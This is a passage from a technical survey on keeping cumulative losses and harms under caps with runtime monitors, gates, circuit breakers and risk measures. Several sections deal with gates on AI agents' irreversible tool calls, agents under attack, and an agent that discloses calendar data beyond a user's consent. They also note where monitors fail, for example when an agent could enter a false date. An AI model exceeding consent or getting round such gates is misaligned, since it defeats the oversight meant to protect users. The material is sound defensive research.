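Here "ite" stands for if-then-else, and newday is true for the first entry after midnight. *Decentralized Stream Runtime Verification for Timed Asynchronous Networks* (2023) uses the same kind of resettable sum as an example.

RTLola, a later version of the language, adds real-time clocks and built-in sliding windows. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) explains that a monitor can recalculate when new data arrives or at a fixed rate, such as once a second. A monitor that only reacts to data can't detect that the system has frozen, because it stops recalculating too. The choice matters for a loss cap that must hold "at every moment", since recalculating only after trades would miss a fall in the price of shares the program is holding.

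RTLola also has a setting that returns a default value until a full window of data exists. This suits the tutorial's example, a drone that should react only if another aircraft approaches for five whole seconds. With a 24-hour loss cap and a default of zero, the setting would leave the program without a working limit for the first 24 hours.

RTLola can keep a separate total for each program by creating a copy of a stream for each identifier it encounters, then add the latest values of all the copies to get the firm's total. Kekatos and colleagues consider stream languages strong at numerical calculation but weaker at matching data over unlimited sets of names, such as arbitrary payees. If they are right, drawdown suits a stream language, while a cap that depends on who approved which payment is easier to write in temporal logic.

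Many caps need neither. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that may not transfer more than a fixed amount c to any recipient in a day. The monitor keeps one counter for each combination of recipient k and day w, and allows a transfer of v only if

spent(k, w) + v ≤ c.

Each new day creates a new key with a counter at zero, so the monitor never has to reset a counter. The counters only go up, which makes this a gross limit. Ray proves that an important question about such policies is decidable, meaning an algorithm can always answer it. The rule still has the midnight problem. It also limits only what each recipient gets, so an assistant that pays 20 recipients can send 20 times c in a day.

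### Caps on what might be lost

All the limits so far count things that have happened. A firm may also want to limit its exposure, but the worst case is often too large to be a useful measure of it. Statistical caps use probabilities instead. The simplest is a cap on expected loss, which is the average loss across all outcomes, weighted by probability. This cap treats a certain loss of $4 and a 4 percent chance of losing $100 as equal.

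Value-at-risk measures only bad outcomes. The 95 percent value-at-risk over some period, such as a day, is the smallest amount that losses have at least a 95 percent chance of not exceeding. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, point out that this is the least a firm can lose in the worst 5 percent of cases, though people often describe it as the most. They compare two portfolios that both have a value-at-risk of €100. One loses exactly €100 in each of its worst cases, while the other's losses in those cases have no upper limit.

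Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, so it does take the size of those losses into account.

Value-at-risk has a second weakness that matters a great deal for limits on totals, which is that the value-at-risk of a combined position can exceed the sum of the values for its parts. For example, two independent positions might each have a 4 percent chance of losing $100 and otherwise lose nothing. Each avoids a loss with a probability of 96 percent, so its 95 percent value-at-risk is zero. The chance that both avoid a loss is 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16 percent, which is below 95 percent, so the pair's 95 percent value-at-risk is $100.

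| Measure | First position | Second position | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $4 | $4 | $8 |
| 95% value-at-risk | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| 95% expected shortfall | $80 | $80 | $103.20 |

For a single position, the worst 5 percent of cases consists of the 4 percent that lose $100 and another 1 percent that lose nothing, so the average loss is $80. For the pair, the worst 5 percent consists of the 0.16 percent in which both positions lose, for a total of $200, and another 4.84 percent in which one position loses $100, so the average loss is $103.20. That is less than $160, the sum of the two separate averages.

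The gap in value-at-risk widens with more positions. A hundred such positions, each with a value-at-risk of zero, have a joint value-at-risk of $700. If a firm gave each position to a different program and capped each program's value-at-risk, every program would comply, and their figures would add up to zero, as if the firm had nothing at risk. Acerbi and colleagues note that firms without a firm-wide calculation commonly add up the figures from separate desks this way. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* mentions a resulting perverse incentive, since a large firm might look safer by splitting into two.

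Acerbi and colleagues prove that expected shortfall, by contrast, is subadditive, meaning that the figure for a combination is at most the sum of the figures for its parts. If each of a firm's ten desks keeps its expected shortfall under $1 million, the firm's is under $10 million. Subadditivity is one of four conditions for a coherent risk measure, and Acerbi and Tasche argue in *Expected Shortfall* that a measure that fails any of them should not be called a risk measure. Rules published by the Bank for International Settlements now require banks that use their own models to calculate expected shortfall every day from the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes, both for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses those models.

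Even so, an expected shortfall cap is a much weaker guarantee than a loss cap. The pair of positions can lose $200, nearly twice its expected shortfall. A monitor also can't establish from one day's losses that a program broke a statistical cap, because the cap applies to probabilities rather than actual losses. Losses will exceed even a correct 95 percent daily value-at-risk figure on about one day in 20.

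The probabilities come from a model, usually fitted to past prices, so the risk figure tends to rise only after a market has become dangerous. Acerbi and colleagues warn that a reported value of €100 can have an unstated uncertainty of €10,000. The same warning applies to expected shortfall. Statistical caps help decide which positions a program may take on, but they need to be combined with a cap on actual losses.

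### When harms share no unit

A limit on a total is easier to write down when losses are measured in money. Acerbi and colleagues say a strength of value-at-risk is that it expresses every kind of financial risk as lost money, whereas older measures used a different unit for each instrument. But software can also delete records, send unwanted emails or expose private data, and these harms have no set price.

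One option is to assign prices to outcomes and cap the sum. If a deleted customer record counts as $100, a $10,000 cap allows 100 deletions, provided the program loses no money. Anyone who finds 100 deletions unacceptable has to raise the price, and the right price for an irreversible action is hard to determine.

Alternatively, each harm can have its own cap, say $10,000, 50 e-mails and no deletions. This removes the need for exchange rates between harms, and causing less of one harm doesn't allow the program to cause more of another. But the program can reach every cap on the same day, and the combined harm may be worse than anyone intended when setting the caps one at a time.

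*Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) provides a theory that covers this case. Its monitors report a value instead of a yes or no, and the value can be a pair of numbers or anything else that has at least a partial order. In a partial order, some values can't be ranked against each other. For example, a day with $5,000 lost and 20 unwanted e-mails is worse than one with $4,000 and 10, but neither better nor worse than one with $8,000 and 3. A monitor can still check each number against its own cap, but it can't rank the $5,000 day against the $8,000 day unless someone first decides how many dollars of loss one unwanted e-mail equals.

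## Which totals can a monitor enforce while the program runs?

A monitor that can calculate a total can't always keep it under a cap. Some requirements fail only over an endless run, so a monitor never has proof of a violation. Others fail because of events that a monitor can't block, such as a fall in prices.

### Safety and liveness

In 1985, Alpern and Schneider sorted requirements by whether a finite record of a run can prove a violation. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) explains the idea with an imaginary "ghost monitor", which watches an endless run and tracks which verdicts are still possible. A requirement is a safety property if, in every run that violates it, the monitor can rule out "satisfied" after finitely many steps. Those steps form a *bad prefix*, because nothing that follows can repair the run. A requirement is a liveness property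 if no finite sequence of steps lets the monitor rule out "satisfied".

"Gross spending never exceeds $100,000" is a safety property. A purchase that takes the total to $100,001 completes a bad prefix, since no later action can reduce gross spending. "The program eventually recovers every loss" is a liveness property, because a program with large losses could still recover them later.

A limit on the long-run average loss is also a liveness property, although it resembles a cap. Suppose a program may lose at most $5 per trade on average in the long run, and it loses $50 on each of its first million trades, or $50 million in total. If it breaks even on every later trade, its average loss drops to $5 at the ten-millionth trade and keeps falling towards zero. So even a million losing trades in a row don't violate the requirement.

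Alpern and Schneider also proved that every requirement combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, a firm might require that a program never hold more than 1,000 shares (safety) and eventually sell everything it buys (liveness).

### Monitors that can only halt a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* considers monitors that can only watch a program and stop it. As Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are requirements where every violating run has a bad prefix, a finite series of opening steps that no compliant run begins with. The monitor sees only the history so far, and it must stop a violating run at some finite step. If a compliant run could begin with the same steps, the monitor would stop that run too.

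For the requirement that the program eventually recovers every loss, halting does harm. Stopping a program while it is behind makes the loss permanent.

A monitor can't enforce every safety property, because some events are outside its control. Basin et al. refine Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can block a trading program's orders, but it can only observe price changes and the passing of time. It can report immediately that an unrealised loss has passed $10,000, but it can't block the price change responsible. To enforce such a limit, it has to restrict in advance something it controls, such as the number of shares the program may hold.

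| Requirement | Type | What a gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending never exceeds $100,000 | Safety | Refuse the purchase that would exceed it |
| Today's realised loss never exceeds $10,000 | Safety | Refuse any order that could exceed it |
| Unrealised loss never exceeds $10,000 | Safety | Report the violation, but not block the price change |
| The program recovers every loss within 30 days | Safety | Report the violation on day 30 |
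| The program eventually recovers every loss | Liveness | Nothing |
| The long-run average loss is at most $5 a trade | Liveness | Enforce a stricter rule instead |

A stricter rule for the last row could require that the total loss never exceed $10,000 plus $5 for every trade so far. This is a safety property, and it implies the original requirement because the $10,000 adds less and less to the average loss per trade as the number of trades grows, approaching zero. But the gate would also stop some programs that met the original requirement, such as one that loses $20,000 on its first 400 trades and then breaks even on every later trade. The rule also doesn't protect the firm much, since at five trades a second the permitted loss reaches $100,000 after an hour.

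### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a more powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress actions and insert them later. Ray illustrates the added power with a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. This rule isn't a safety property, since a missing confirmation could still arrive. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding each payment until its confirmation comes and then releasing both, so a payment that is never confirmed never goes out.

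A gate that must decide on the payment immediately can be wrong either way. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow, and if it refuses, it may block a run that would have complied.

Holding an action back works only if the action has the same effect later. A payment usually does, but a delayed order to buy shares goes through at a different price. An edit automaton can't guarantee that a program recovers its losses. It would have to hold each losing trade until a winning one followed, but nobody knows what a trade will lose until it has gone through. Balancer's chained swaps suit this approach better because they settle only at the end.

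### "At most" and "at least"

Henzinger and colleagues extend safety from yes-or-no requirements to quantities, such as the largest loss a program reaches during a run. They call a quantity safe if a monitor can refute, after finitely many steps, any false claim that the quantity is *at least* some value. They call it co-safe if the same is true of any false claim that it is *at most* some value.

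A loss cap is an "at most" claim about the largest loss in a run. That quantity is co-safe, meaning that a monitor can refute any false "at most" claim about it while the program runs. The monitor stores the largest loss so far, which can only rise, and refutes the claim "at most $10,000" as soon as the stored loss passes $10,000. It can never refute "at least $10,000", because the program may lose more later.

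The terms are easy to confuse because the requirement that losses never exceed $10,000 is still a safety property in the yes-or-no sense. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) proves that if all the possible values can be ranked, as amounts of money can, a quantity is co-safe exactly when "at most v" is a safety property for every v. If a firm writes the same cap as "the lowest profit is at least −$10,000", the quantity is now the lowest profit, which is safe rather than co-safe because the cap is an "at least" claim.

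A monitor may be unable to refute a claim that a long-run average is above or below a given value. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a system's average response time, for which every value from zero to infinity remains possible whatever the monitor has observed so far.

A monitor can sometimes narrow the range of possible values without determining the true one. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK*, model the power consumption of a device. If the device stays in low-power mode forever, its long-run average is 2, but a monitor can't rule out an average of 4 from any finite record. Their software can instead track the highest and lowest values still possible, or the average so far.

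Discounted totals, which give later amounts less weight, are both safe and co-safe. Suppose each day's gain or loss is at most $10,000 and counts 10 percent less than the previous day's. After 50 days, all later gains and losses together can change the discounted total by at most about $515. Because later amounts count for so little, the total is easy to monitor but makes a poor loss cap. A $10,000 loss on day 51, for example, counts as only about $52.

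### Gates on irreversible actions

AI agents use software tools to send money and e-mails, and they often can't undo these actions. Ray asks what a gate can enforce when it must decide on each such action before it happens. The gate has to be *sound*, meaning no sequence of proposals from the agent results in a violation. It also has to be *transparent*, meaning it never blocks or changes an action in a compliant sequence.

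Ray proves that a deterministic gate can be both sound and transparent for a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory can distinguish bad prefixes from good ones. Such a gate follows the sequence of actions and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix.

A transparent gate cannot soundly enforce a policy that is not a safety property. Some endless sequence of actions violates such a policy, even though every finite part from the start could also begin a compliant sequence. Suppose an agent proposes this sequence one action at a time. At each step, the actions so far, including the proposed one, could begin a compliant sequence, so a transparent gate has to allow the next action. It therefore allows the entire violating sequence, which means it isn't sound.

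Neither randomizing the gate's decisions nor letting it rewrite actions extends what it can enforce, although a rewritten action can be more useful than a refusal.

The daily transfer cap from the previous section meets both conditions. Suppose the cap is $1,000 per recipient and the agent has already sent someone $900 today. The gate refuses a further $150, and the counter stays at $900 because the refused transfer had no effect. The gate can then allow a transfer of $100. The date must come from a clock that the agent can't influence, because otherwise the agent could start a new counter by entering tomorrow's date.

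The cap holds no matter how the agent reacts to a refusal, for example by splitting a transfer into smaller ones. But the proof assumes that the gate's information about each action is correct. This is realistic for amounts and recipients, but less so for, say, whether an e-mail contains personal data, which an AI model may have to judge. If the model misses one in five e-mails that contain personal data, a cap of 50 such e-mails lets about 62 through.

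Ray's experiments show that relying on a model's judgement can seriously disrupt an agent's work. In 949 runs of an agent under attack, a gate that used a small language model cut the number of successful attacks from 45 to 4. It also blocked 78 percent of the agent's tool calls, and the agent's task completion rate fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. Blocking also changed the agent's later behaviour. In a paired comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but 5 succeeded only with it.

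### Why a policy can be easy to run and hard to analyse

Before using a policy, an engineer may want to check that it can block something, since a cap that can never trigger is probably a mistake. Ray proves that this check is undecidable for policies with two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every such policy. Many individual policies are still easy to check.

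The proof uses the fact that two such counters and a list of instructions can simulate any computer program. Given a program, Ray constructs a policy that carries out one of the program's instructions with each action and detects a violation only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could determine whether the policy ever blocks anything could also determine whether the program ever finishes, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

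The check becomes possible if counters can only rise. Suppose a policy compares total spending only with $10,000. Once the total passes $10,000, it can't come back down, so the policy can treat all larger totals alike. In whole dollars, that leaves 10,002 cases: the totals from 0 to 10,000, and "more than 10,000". If every recipient has a separate counter under the same rule, checking one recipient is enough, because a recipient who can exceed the cap can do so without help from the others. The algorithm then has a finite number of cases to search, which may be slow, but the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the policy.

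Ray's result requires the policy to compare counters only with fixed numbers, not with each other. A program's total gains and total losses can only rise, but the difference between them can rise or fall, so comparing the two would reintroduce a counter that can fall. The result therefore covers caps on gross spending but not caps on net loss.

A drawdown cap is simpler to monitor than a net loss cap. Drawdown can fall, but never below zero, and the monitor doesn't need to distinguish values above the cap, so there are again finitely many cases in whole dollars. A net loss cap has infinitely many, because a program can build up profits without limit and the monitor has to track the full amount.

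The gate remains easy to run even when no algorithm can analyse the policy, because it only has to decide on the next action, whereas the analysis has to cover every possible future. For the transfer cap, each decision takes one addition and one comparison. Even the policy that imitates a computer program executes only one instruction per action.

### Requirements that compare runs

Agents can also accumulate harms other than lost money. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that share calendar information. A user consents to a certain amount of disclosure, and the agent exceeds that amount through several disclosures that are each acceptable on their own. Staying within the agreed amount is a safety property of a single run, so a monitor can enforce it if it records what the agent has already disclosed.

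Pandey and colleagues tested this with the language model Qwen3-30B, running it 60 times under each of three conditions. Without a guard, the model exceeded the user's consent in 22 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose made almost no difference, with 20 violations. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure prevented all violations, and it blocked nothing in 120 control runs that contained nothing to prevent. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the user's consent even without a guard, so the need for the guard depended on the model.

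Keeping the history doesn't help a monitor enforce every requirement. Suppose a user lets a scheduling assistant reveal when she is free, but not why she is busy. In one run, she has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, she has a confidential interview at the same time as that meeting, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so neither offer breaks a rule by itself. But the runs differ only in why she is busy, so the assistant's choice may have depended on that reason.

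The requirement is that any two runs with the same task and the same authorised information disclose the same thing. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks single runs can't detect violations without raising false alarms. A single run always agrees with itself, so no run violates the requirement on its own. A monitor that never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run.

Developers can accept false alarms, for example by blocking every disclosure after the assistant has read a confidential reason. They can also compare runs as they happen or in a later audit. Or they can prevent the problem by generating each offer from the free and busy times alone.

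Pandey and colleagues then asked nine language models to judge the scheduling example, using ten scenarios repeated three times each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in the 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 trials, but also in 1 of 30 harmless trials. All nine caught an obvious violation every time. When the models could compare both runs, eight detected the problem in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17.

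The models lacked the information they needed on single actions, so their failures there don't show that they are weak. Llama-4-Maverick's result shows that a model can still miss the problem when it has both runs.

An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no leak of this kind in 80 trials. An early analysis had reported one, but only because the measuring program counted a chance difference in wording as a leak. If an agent chooses partly at random, even comparing many runs gives only statistical evidence.

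This difficulty arises when a requirement concerns what the program would have done with different information. For example, if a rule says that a broker's own trading must not depend on its customers' confidential orders, no single day's record of the broker's trades can prove a violation. A total across several runs doesn't raise this difficulty, because a firm can join the logs and count them as one run.

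### Limits on an average

A limit on an average becomes a safety property if it applies after a fixed number of decisions. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues use this in *Fairness Shields* (2024) to limit the gap between two groups' acceptance rates, for example among job applicants. Their "shield" receives each recommendation from a decision-making program and can reverse it, with a penalty for each reversal.

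The shield has to plan further ahead than a gate on spending. Refusing a purchase doesn't change total spending, so a spending gate only has to block a purchase that would exceed the cap. But rejecting an applicant changes the acceptance rate of that applicant's group. Suppose the acceptance rates of two groups may differ by at most 10 percentage points after 100 applicants. After 98, the program has accepted 30 of 49 people from group A and 15 of 49 from group B, and one applicant from each group remains. Even if the shield rejects the last applicant from A and accepts the last from B, the rates will be 60 and 32 percent, so it is already too late to meet the limit.

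The shield therefore works backward from the end. It assigns a penalty of zero to every final result within the limit and an infinite penalty to every other result. For each earlier situation, it calculates the expected penalty for accepting or rejecting the applicant, including the penalty for any reversal, and chooses the option with the lower total. The infinite penalty rules out any choice that could make a violation unavoidable. The calculation uses estimates of who will apply and what the program will recommend. Poor estimates make the total penalty for reversals higher than necessary, but they don't weaken the guarantee that the final result will stay within the limit.

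Four counters are enough to describe each situation: the number of applicants and the number accepted from each of the two groups. Histories with the same counts are interchangeable, so the calculation for 100 decisions took only about a second.

In simulations on standard datasets, unshielded programs exceeded the limit on the acceptance gap in 44 percent of cases, and a similar limit that counted only qualified people in 65 percent. Shielded programs never exceeded either limit. With the limit set at 10 percentage points, the shield lowered accuracy by less than 9 points when enforcing the first limit, but by about 60 points in the worst case when enforcing the second.

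The guarantee applies to each period separately and may fail over several periods combined. Two days that each stay within a $10,000 cap together stay within $20,000, but a gap between two groups' acceptance rates can be small in each period and large overall. Suppose 1 person from group A and 99 from group B apply in the first period, and the program rejects them all. In the second period, 99 from A and 1 from B apply, and it accepts them all. The gap is zero in each period, but over both periods the program has accepted 99 percent of A and 1 percent of B. Cano and colleagues therefore also built a shield that takes earlier periods into account. It met the limit in every simulated run of ten periods, though its guarantee requires enough applicants from both groups.

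Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, return to the long-run average. In their example, two companies bid equally for advertising space, so each should get half of the ads in the long run and between 40 and 60 percent at any time after an initial period. Their shield reverses decisions at random, with a probability that grows as the share moves away from half. With high probability, the share stays within the range and converges to half. A simple shield reverses a decision only when the share is about to leave the range.

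The new shield is consistent with the theorems of Schneider and Ray because it drops some of the theorems' requirements. It interferes with sequences that might have complied anyway and accepts a small chance of failure. Its strongest guarantees also assume that the original decisions are independent and have fixed probabilities. The shield must also be able to replace one company's ad with the other's, whereas no monitor can turn a losing trade into a winning one.

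## How early must a system stop to stay under its cap?

Both a gate and a circuit breaker have to act before the total reaches the cap. A gate must leave room for actions that haven't finished, and a breaker must leave room for what the program will lose as it stops and sells its holdings after the breaker triggers.

### Setting money aside before each action

The trading program's gate in the first section checked each order as if all earlier orders had finished. But a program can have dozens of outstanding orders whose losses aren't yet in the total. The gate can account for these losses with a *reservation*, an amount it sets aside from the cap before an action and later confirms or releases.

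Let S be the losses that are already final, R the sum of all current reservations, w the most the new action could lose, and C the cap. The gate admits the action only if

S + R + w ≤ C.

The gate then adds w to R. When the action finishes, the gate removes w from R and adds the actual loss to S. The actual loss is at most w, so this step doesn't raise S + R. The admission rule keeps S + R at or below C, so the final loss stays within the cap no matter how many actions overlap.

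Suppose the cap is $10,000, the program has lost $9,800, and three orders are outstanding with $50 reserved for each. The gate admits a fourth order, which brings losses plus reserves to $10,000, and refuses a fifth. If two of the outstanding orders then lose only $10 each, that frees $80, and the gate can admit another order.

The check and the reservation must happen as one indivisible step, or two orders could both reserve the last $50. This is harder to guarantee when several machines share the cap. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) applies the rule to AI agents at three levels, so an action goes ahead only if enough budget remains for the agent, its workflow and the organisation that owns them. When an action's result is unknown, for example because the connection failed after a payment was sent, the system in *Agent libOS* (2026) counts the full reservation as spent unless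 it has a better measurement.

The hard part is choosing w. If the program buys shares and holds them, w must cover later price falls, and the reservation has to stay in place until the program sells. Short sales have no finite worst case, so the firm has to assume a maximum price rise. Mohammadi reserves each action's 95 percent value-at-risk. With that choice, the ledger guarantees that the reserved amounts stay within the budget, but actual losses can still exceed it.

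Setting w too high slows the program down. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tests a gate on AI spending whose default estimates are four to six times the actual cost. The excess matters little if calls run one at a time, because the gate releases it before the next call. If 100 calls run at once, each costing $1 and reserving $5, the reservations take up $500 of the cap to cover $100 of spending. Setting w too low is worse, because the program can then exceed its cap. Khan warns that this can happen with AI models whose providers bill for hidden reasoning, which the caller's limit on output length doesn't cover.

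### Stopping after a measured loss

A circuit breaker needs a worst-case figure for the speed of the loss. Suppose a faulty program loses money at a rate r, and the breaker triggers when the loss reaches T. The program keeps losing for a delay d, while the monitor updates its total and the firm's systems cancel orders. Closing the remaining positions then costs K. The final loss is

T + r·d + K,

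so the breaker must trigger at or below C − r·d − K.

For example, a program with a loss cap of $10 million might lose $10 million a minute and have a closing cost of $2 million. With a delay of 30 seconds, it loses $5 million during the delay and $2 million on closing, so the breaker must trigger at $3 million. With a delay of 45 seconds, it loses $7.5 million during the delay, so the breaker must trigger at $0.5 million. At 48 seconds, the threshold reaches zero and a breaker can no longer keep losses within the cap.

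A breaker set to trigger at the cap will always overshoot it if r·d or K is above zero. Mohammadi's simulated breaker overshot its cap, and the later its data arrived, the more it overshot.

The firm has to assume the fastest loss rate it could plausibly face, since a 30-second delay leaves no room under the cap if the program loses $16 million a minute. That rate depends largely on how big the program's positions can get, which a gate can limit. If a position limit halves both the loss rate and the closing cost, a breaker with a 30-second delay can wait until losses reach $6.5 million.

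### How often would a healthy program trigger the breaker?

A low threshold also stops programs that have nothing wrong with them. If a healthy strategy's daily results follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million, it ends the day more than $3 million down on about 0.135 percent of days. The breaker monitors losses throughout the day, so it also triggers on days when the strategy would have recovered by the close.

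The *reflection principle* gives the chance that the loss reaches a threshold at any time during the day. Once the loss reaches $3 million, a further fall is as likely as a recovery, so half of these days end with a larger loss and half with a smaller one. Every day that ends more than $3 million down must have passed through that level. The chance of reaching the threshold is therefore twice the chance of ending the day beyond it:

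P(loss reaches T) = 2·Φ(−T/σ),

where σ is the daily standard deviation and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For the example, with 252 trading days a year, this gives:

| Delay | Breaker must trigger at | Days with a false stop | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | $5.5 million | Almost none | Almost none |
| 30 seconds | $3 million | 0.27% | 0.7 |
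| 40 seconds | $1.33 million | 18% | 46 |
| 45 seconds | $0.5 million | 62% | 155 |

With fifteen extra seconds, a breaker goes from stopping a healthy program about twice in three years to stopping it on most days. If closing positions cost $2 million per false stop, the yearly cost would rise from about $1.4 million to $310 million.

People are unlikely to tolerate a control that interrupts them this often. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that automatically pulls F-16 fighter jets away from the ground. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

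The formula assumes zero average profit, but including a realistic average profit changes the results little over one day. If the strategy has a Sharpe ratio (average yearly profit above the safe interest rate, divided by its yearly standard deviation) of 2, it reaches the $3 million threshold on 0.18 percent of days instead of 0.27 percent, and the $0.5 million threshold on 58 percent instead of 62 percent.

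The choice of total matters more. A $3 million limit on drawdown triggers on about 0.54 percent of days if the peak resets every morning. If the peak carries over, small losses on different days can add up. A formula in *Drawdowns of diffusions* (2024) implies that a strategy with no average profit takes T²/σ² days on average to fall by T from its peak, where σ is the standard deviation of daily profit. If σ is $1 million, a $3 million fall takes nine trading days on average, which means about 28 stops a year if the peak resets after each one.

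Even profitable strategies can have deep drawdowns. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, calculate that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a daily standard deviation of $1 million has a 5 percent chance of being at least $24 million below its peak after ten years. A firm that measures drawdown from a peak carried over for years therefore needs a much larger cap than a firm that resets the peak daily.

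### Fat tails and price jumps

These figures also assume that profits move in many small, independent steps and that volatility, the typical size of the moves, stays constant. Real returns have fat tails, meaning extreme results are more common than a normal distribution predicts, partly because volatility changes.

Suppose the daily standard deviation is $2 million on one day in ten and about $0.82 million on the others, so the overall figure is still $1 million. The $3 million breaker then triggers on about 1.4 percent of days, five times as often as before, and nearly all of those days are volatile ones. The $0.5 million breaker triggers on 57 percent of days instead of 62, because most days are calmer.

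The size of the effect depends on the strategy. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) simulated strategies with the same Sharpe ratio and volatility over three years, and compared the drawdown that one run in ten exceeded. For strategies that make steady small gains and occasional large losses, this drawdown was about 1.3 times the normal model's figure. For market-neutral strategies, which balance purchases against short sales, it was within 7 percent of that figure. Uncertainty about the true Sharpe ratio raised the drawdown by 23 percent. These results cover years rather than single days, so they can't be used directly to correct the false-stop rates in the table.

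A price jump can also push the loss past the threshold before the breaker triggers. Suppose the program is down $2.5 million when sudden news costs it another $4 million at once. The breaker triggers at $6.5 million instead of $3 million, and with the same delay and closing cost, the final loss is $13.5 million. To allow for a jump of size J, the firm has to subtract J from the threshold as well. In the example with a 30-second delay, allowing for a $3 million jump lowers the threshold to zero. The firm can reduce the jump loss by holding a smaller position, but not by using a faster breaker.

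### Does stopping save money on average?

Whether a stop saves money depends on whether past losses predict further losses. *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?* (Kaminski and Lo, 2014) studies rules that move an investor into a safe asset after a specified loss and back after a gain. If returns follow a random walk, so that past returns don't predict future ones, such a rule always lowers the expected return because it sometimes takes the investor out of the asset with the higher expected return. If returns have momentum, so that losses tend to follow losses, the rule can raise the expected return. In futures data from 1993 to 2011, one version that switched between US stocks and bonds raised returns by 1.5 percent and reduced volatility by 5 percent.

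A software fault like Knight's is an extreme case of momentum, because the program will probably keep losing until somebody stops it, while the healthy strategy in the false-stop calculation has no momentum. The size of a loss alone doesn't show which of the two a breaker is stopping, so a firm has to weigh the cost of many false stops against the cost of a rare runaway.

### Shrinking positions as the limit approaches

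A breaker lets the program trade at full size until its loss reaches the threshold, then stops it completely. Researchers who model drawdown limits mathematically have mostly studied a more gradual approach, which reduces positions as the loss grows.

*Portfolio Benchmarking under Drawdown Constraint and Stochastic Sharpe Ratio* (2016) traces this work to Grossman and Zhou, who studied an investor whose wealth must never fall below a fixed fraction of its peak. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) gives their solution for an investor who wants the fastest long-run growth. Let V be the current value of the account, M its highest value so far, and λ the fraction of the peak that it must keep. The investor should put

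k·(V − λM)

into the risky asset, where k is the multiple of the account that the investor would put there without a limit.

Suppose k is 2 and the account must keep 90 percent of its $100 million peak. At the peak, the investor holds $20 million of the risky asset. After a loss of $5 million the holding drops to $10 million, and after a loss of $9 million it drops to $2 million. If prices move continuously and the investor can adjust at every moment, the account never reaches the $90 million floor. This resembles the first section's rule, which let each trade lose at most half of what remained of the cap.

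It also withstands sudden price falls fairly well. When k is 2, the risky holding is always twice the distance to the floor, so the account drops below the floor only if the price suddenly falls by more than 50 percent. When k is 10, a sudden fall of more than 10 percent is enough.

The floor slows growth. The formulas in *Optimal portfolios of a long-term investor with floor or drawdown constraints* (2013) imply that a floor at 90 percent of the peak reduces the highest long-run growth this investor can achieve, measured above the safe interest rate, to a tenth of what it would be without a floor. The formulas assume that prices move continuously.

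Cvitanić and Karatzas extended Grossman and Zhou's result to several risky assets. Cherny and Obłój (2011), in *Portfolio optimisation under non-linear drawdown constraints in a semimartingale financial model*, covered a much wider range of price models and drawdown limits. They proved that the problem is equivalent to one without a limit in which the investor values wealth differently.

This theory describes a strategy that works as intended. Faulty software might not follow the rule, so a separate gate would have to calculate the permitted position and refuse any order that would exceed it.

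### When halting makes things worse

Stopping can lead to losses beyond the closing cost, which is all the calculations so far have counted for it. Suppose a program buys $50 million of shares and is about to sell $50 million of futures to protect the firm against a fall in the market. If a breaker halts the program between the two trades, the firm holds the shares without protection, and a 2 percent fall costs it $1 million. A gate can avoid this by reserving enough for both trades before it admits the first.

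Unfinished work is a problem outside trading too. In an experiment in *Green SARC* (2026), a gate on AI agents' computing costs always kept spending within budget. With a quarter of the usual budget, it admitted 90 percent of the steps that agents attempted, but agents finished only 49 percent of their tasks. Reserving the cost of a whole task at the start would leave fewer tasks half done, though the agents would also start fewer.

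Some positions can't be sold when the breaker triggers. On exchanges with a hard daily price limit, a program may find no buyers once the price has fallen to the limit. The $2 million closing cost is then only a guess. If closing costs $5 million instead, a program whose breaker triggered at $3 million loses $13 million in total.

Other people may also depend on the program. If it pays a company's suppliers, for example, a halt meant to protect the company leaves the suppliers unpaid.

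Even cancelling orders can add risk, for example when one of them was meant to reduce a position. FIA therefore recommends that exchanges make automatic cancellation after a lost connection optional. It also says that message-rate limits should never block a request to cancel an order, since a firm in trouble may need to cancel many at once.

### Warn, restrict, unwind, shut down

A firm can respond in stages instead of stopping everything at one threshold. With the $10 million cap and a 30-second delay, the stages might be:

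| Trigger | Response | Days on which a healthy strategy triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of $1.5 million | Warn staff | 13% |
| Loss of $2 million | Allow only orders that reduce positions | 4.6% |
| Loss of $3 million | Cancel other orders and unwind positions | 0.27% |
| Unwinding fails, or records disagree | Shut down and hand over to staff | Not covered by the model |

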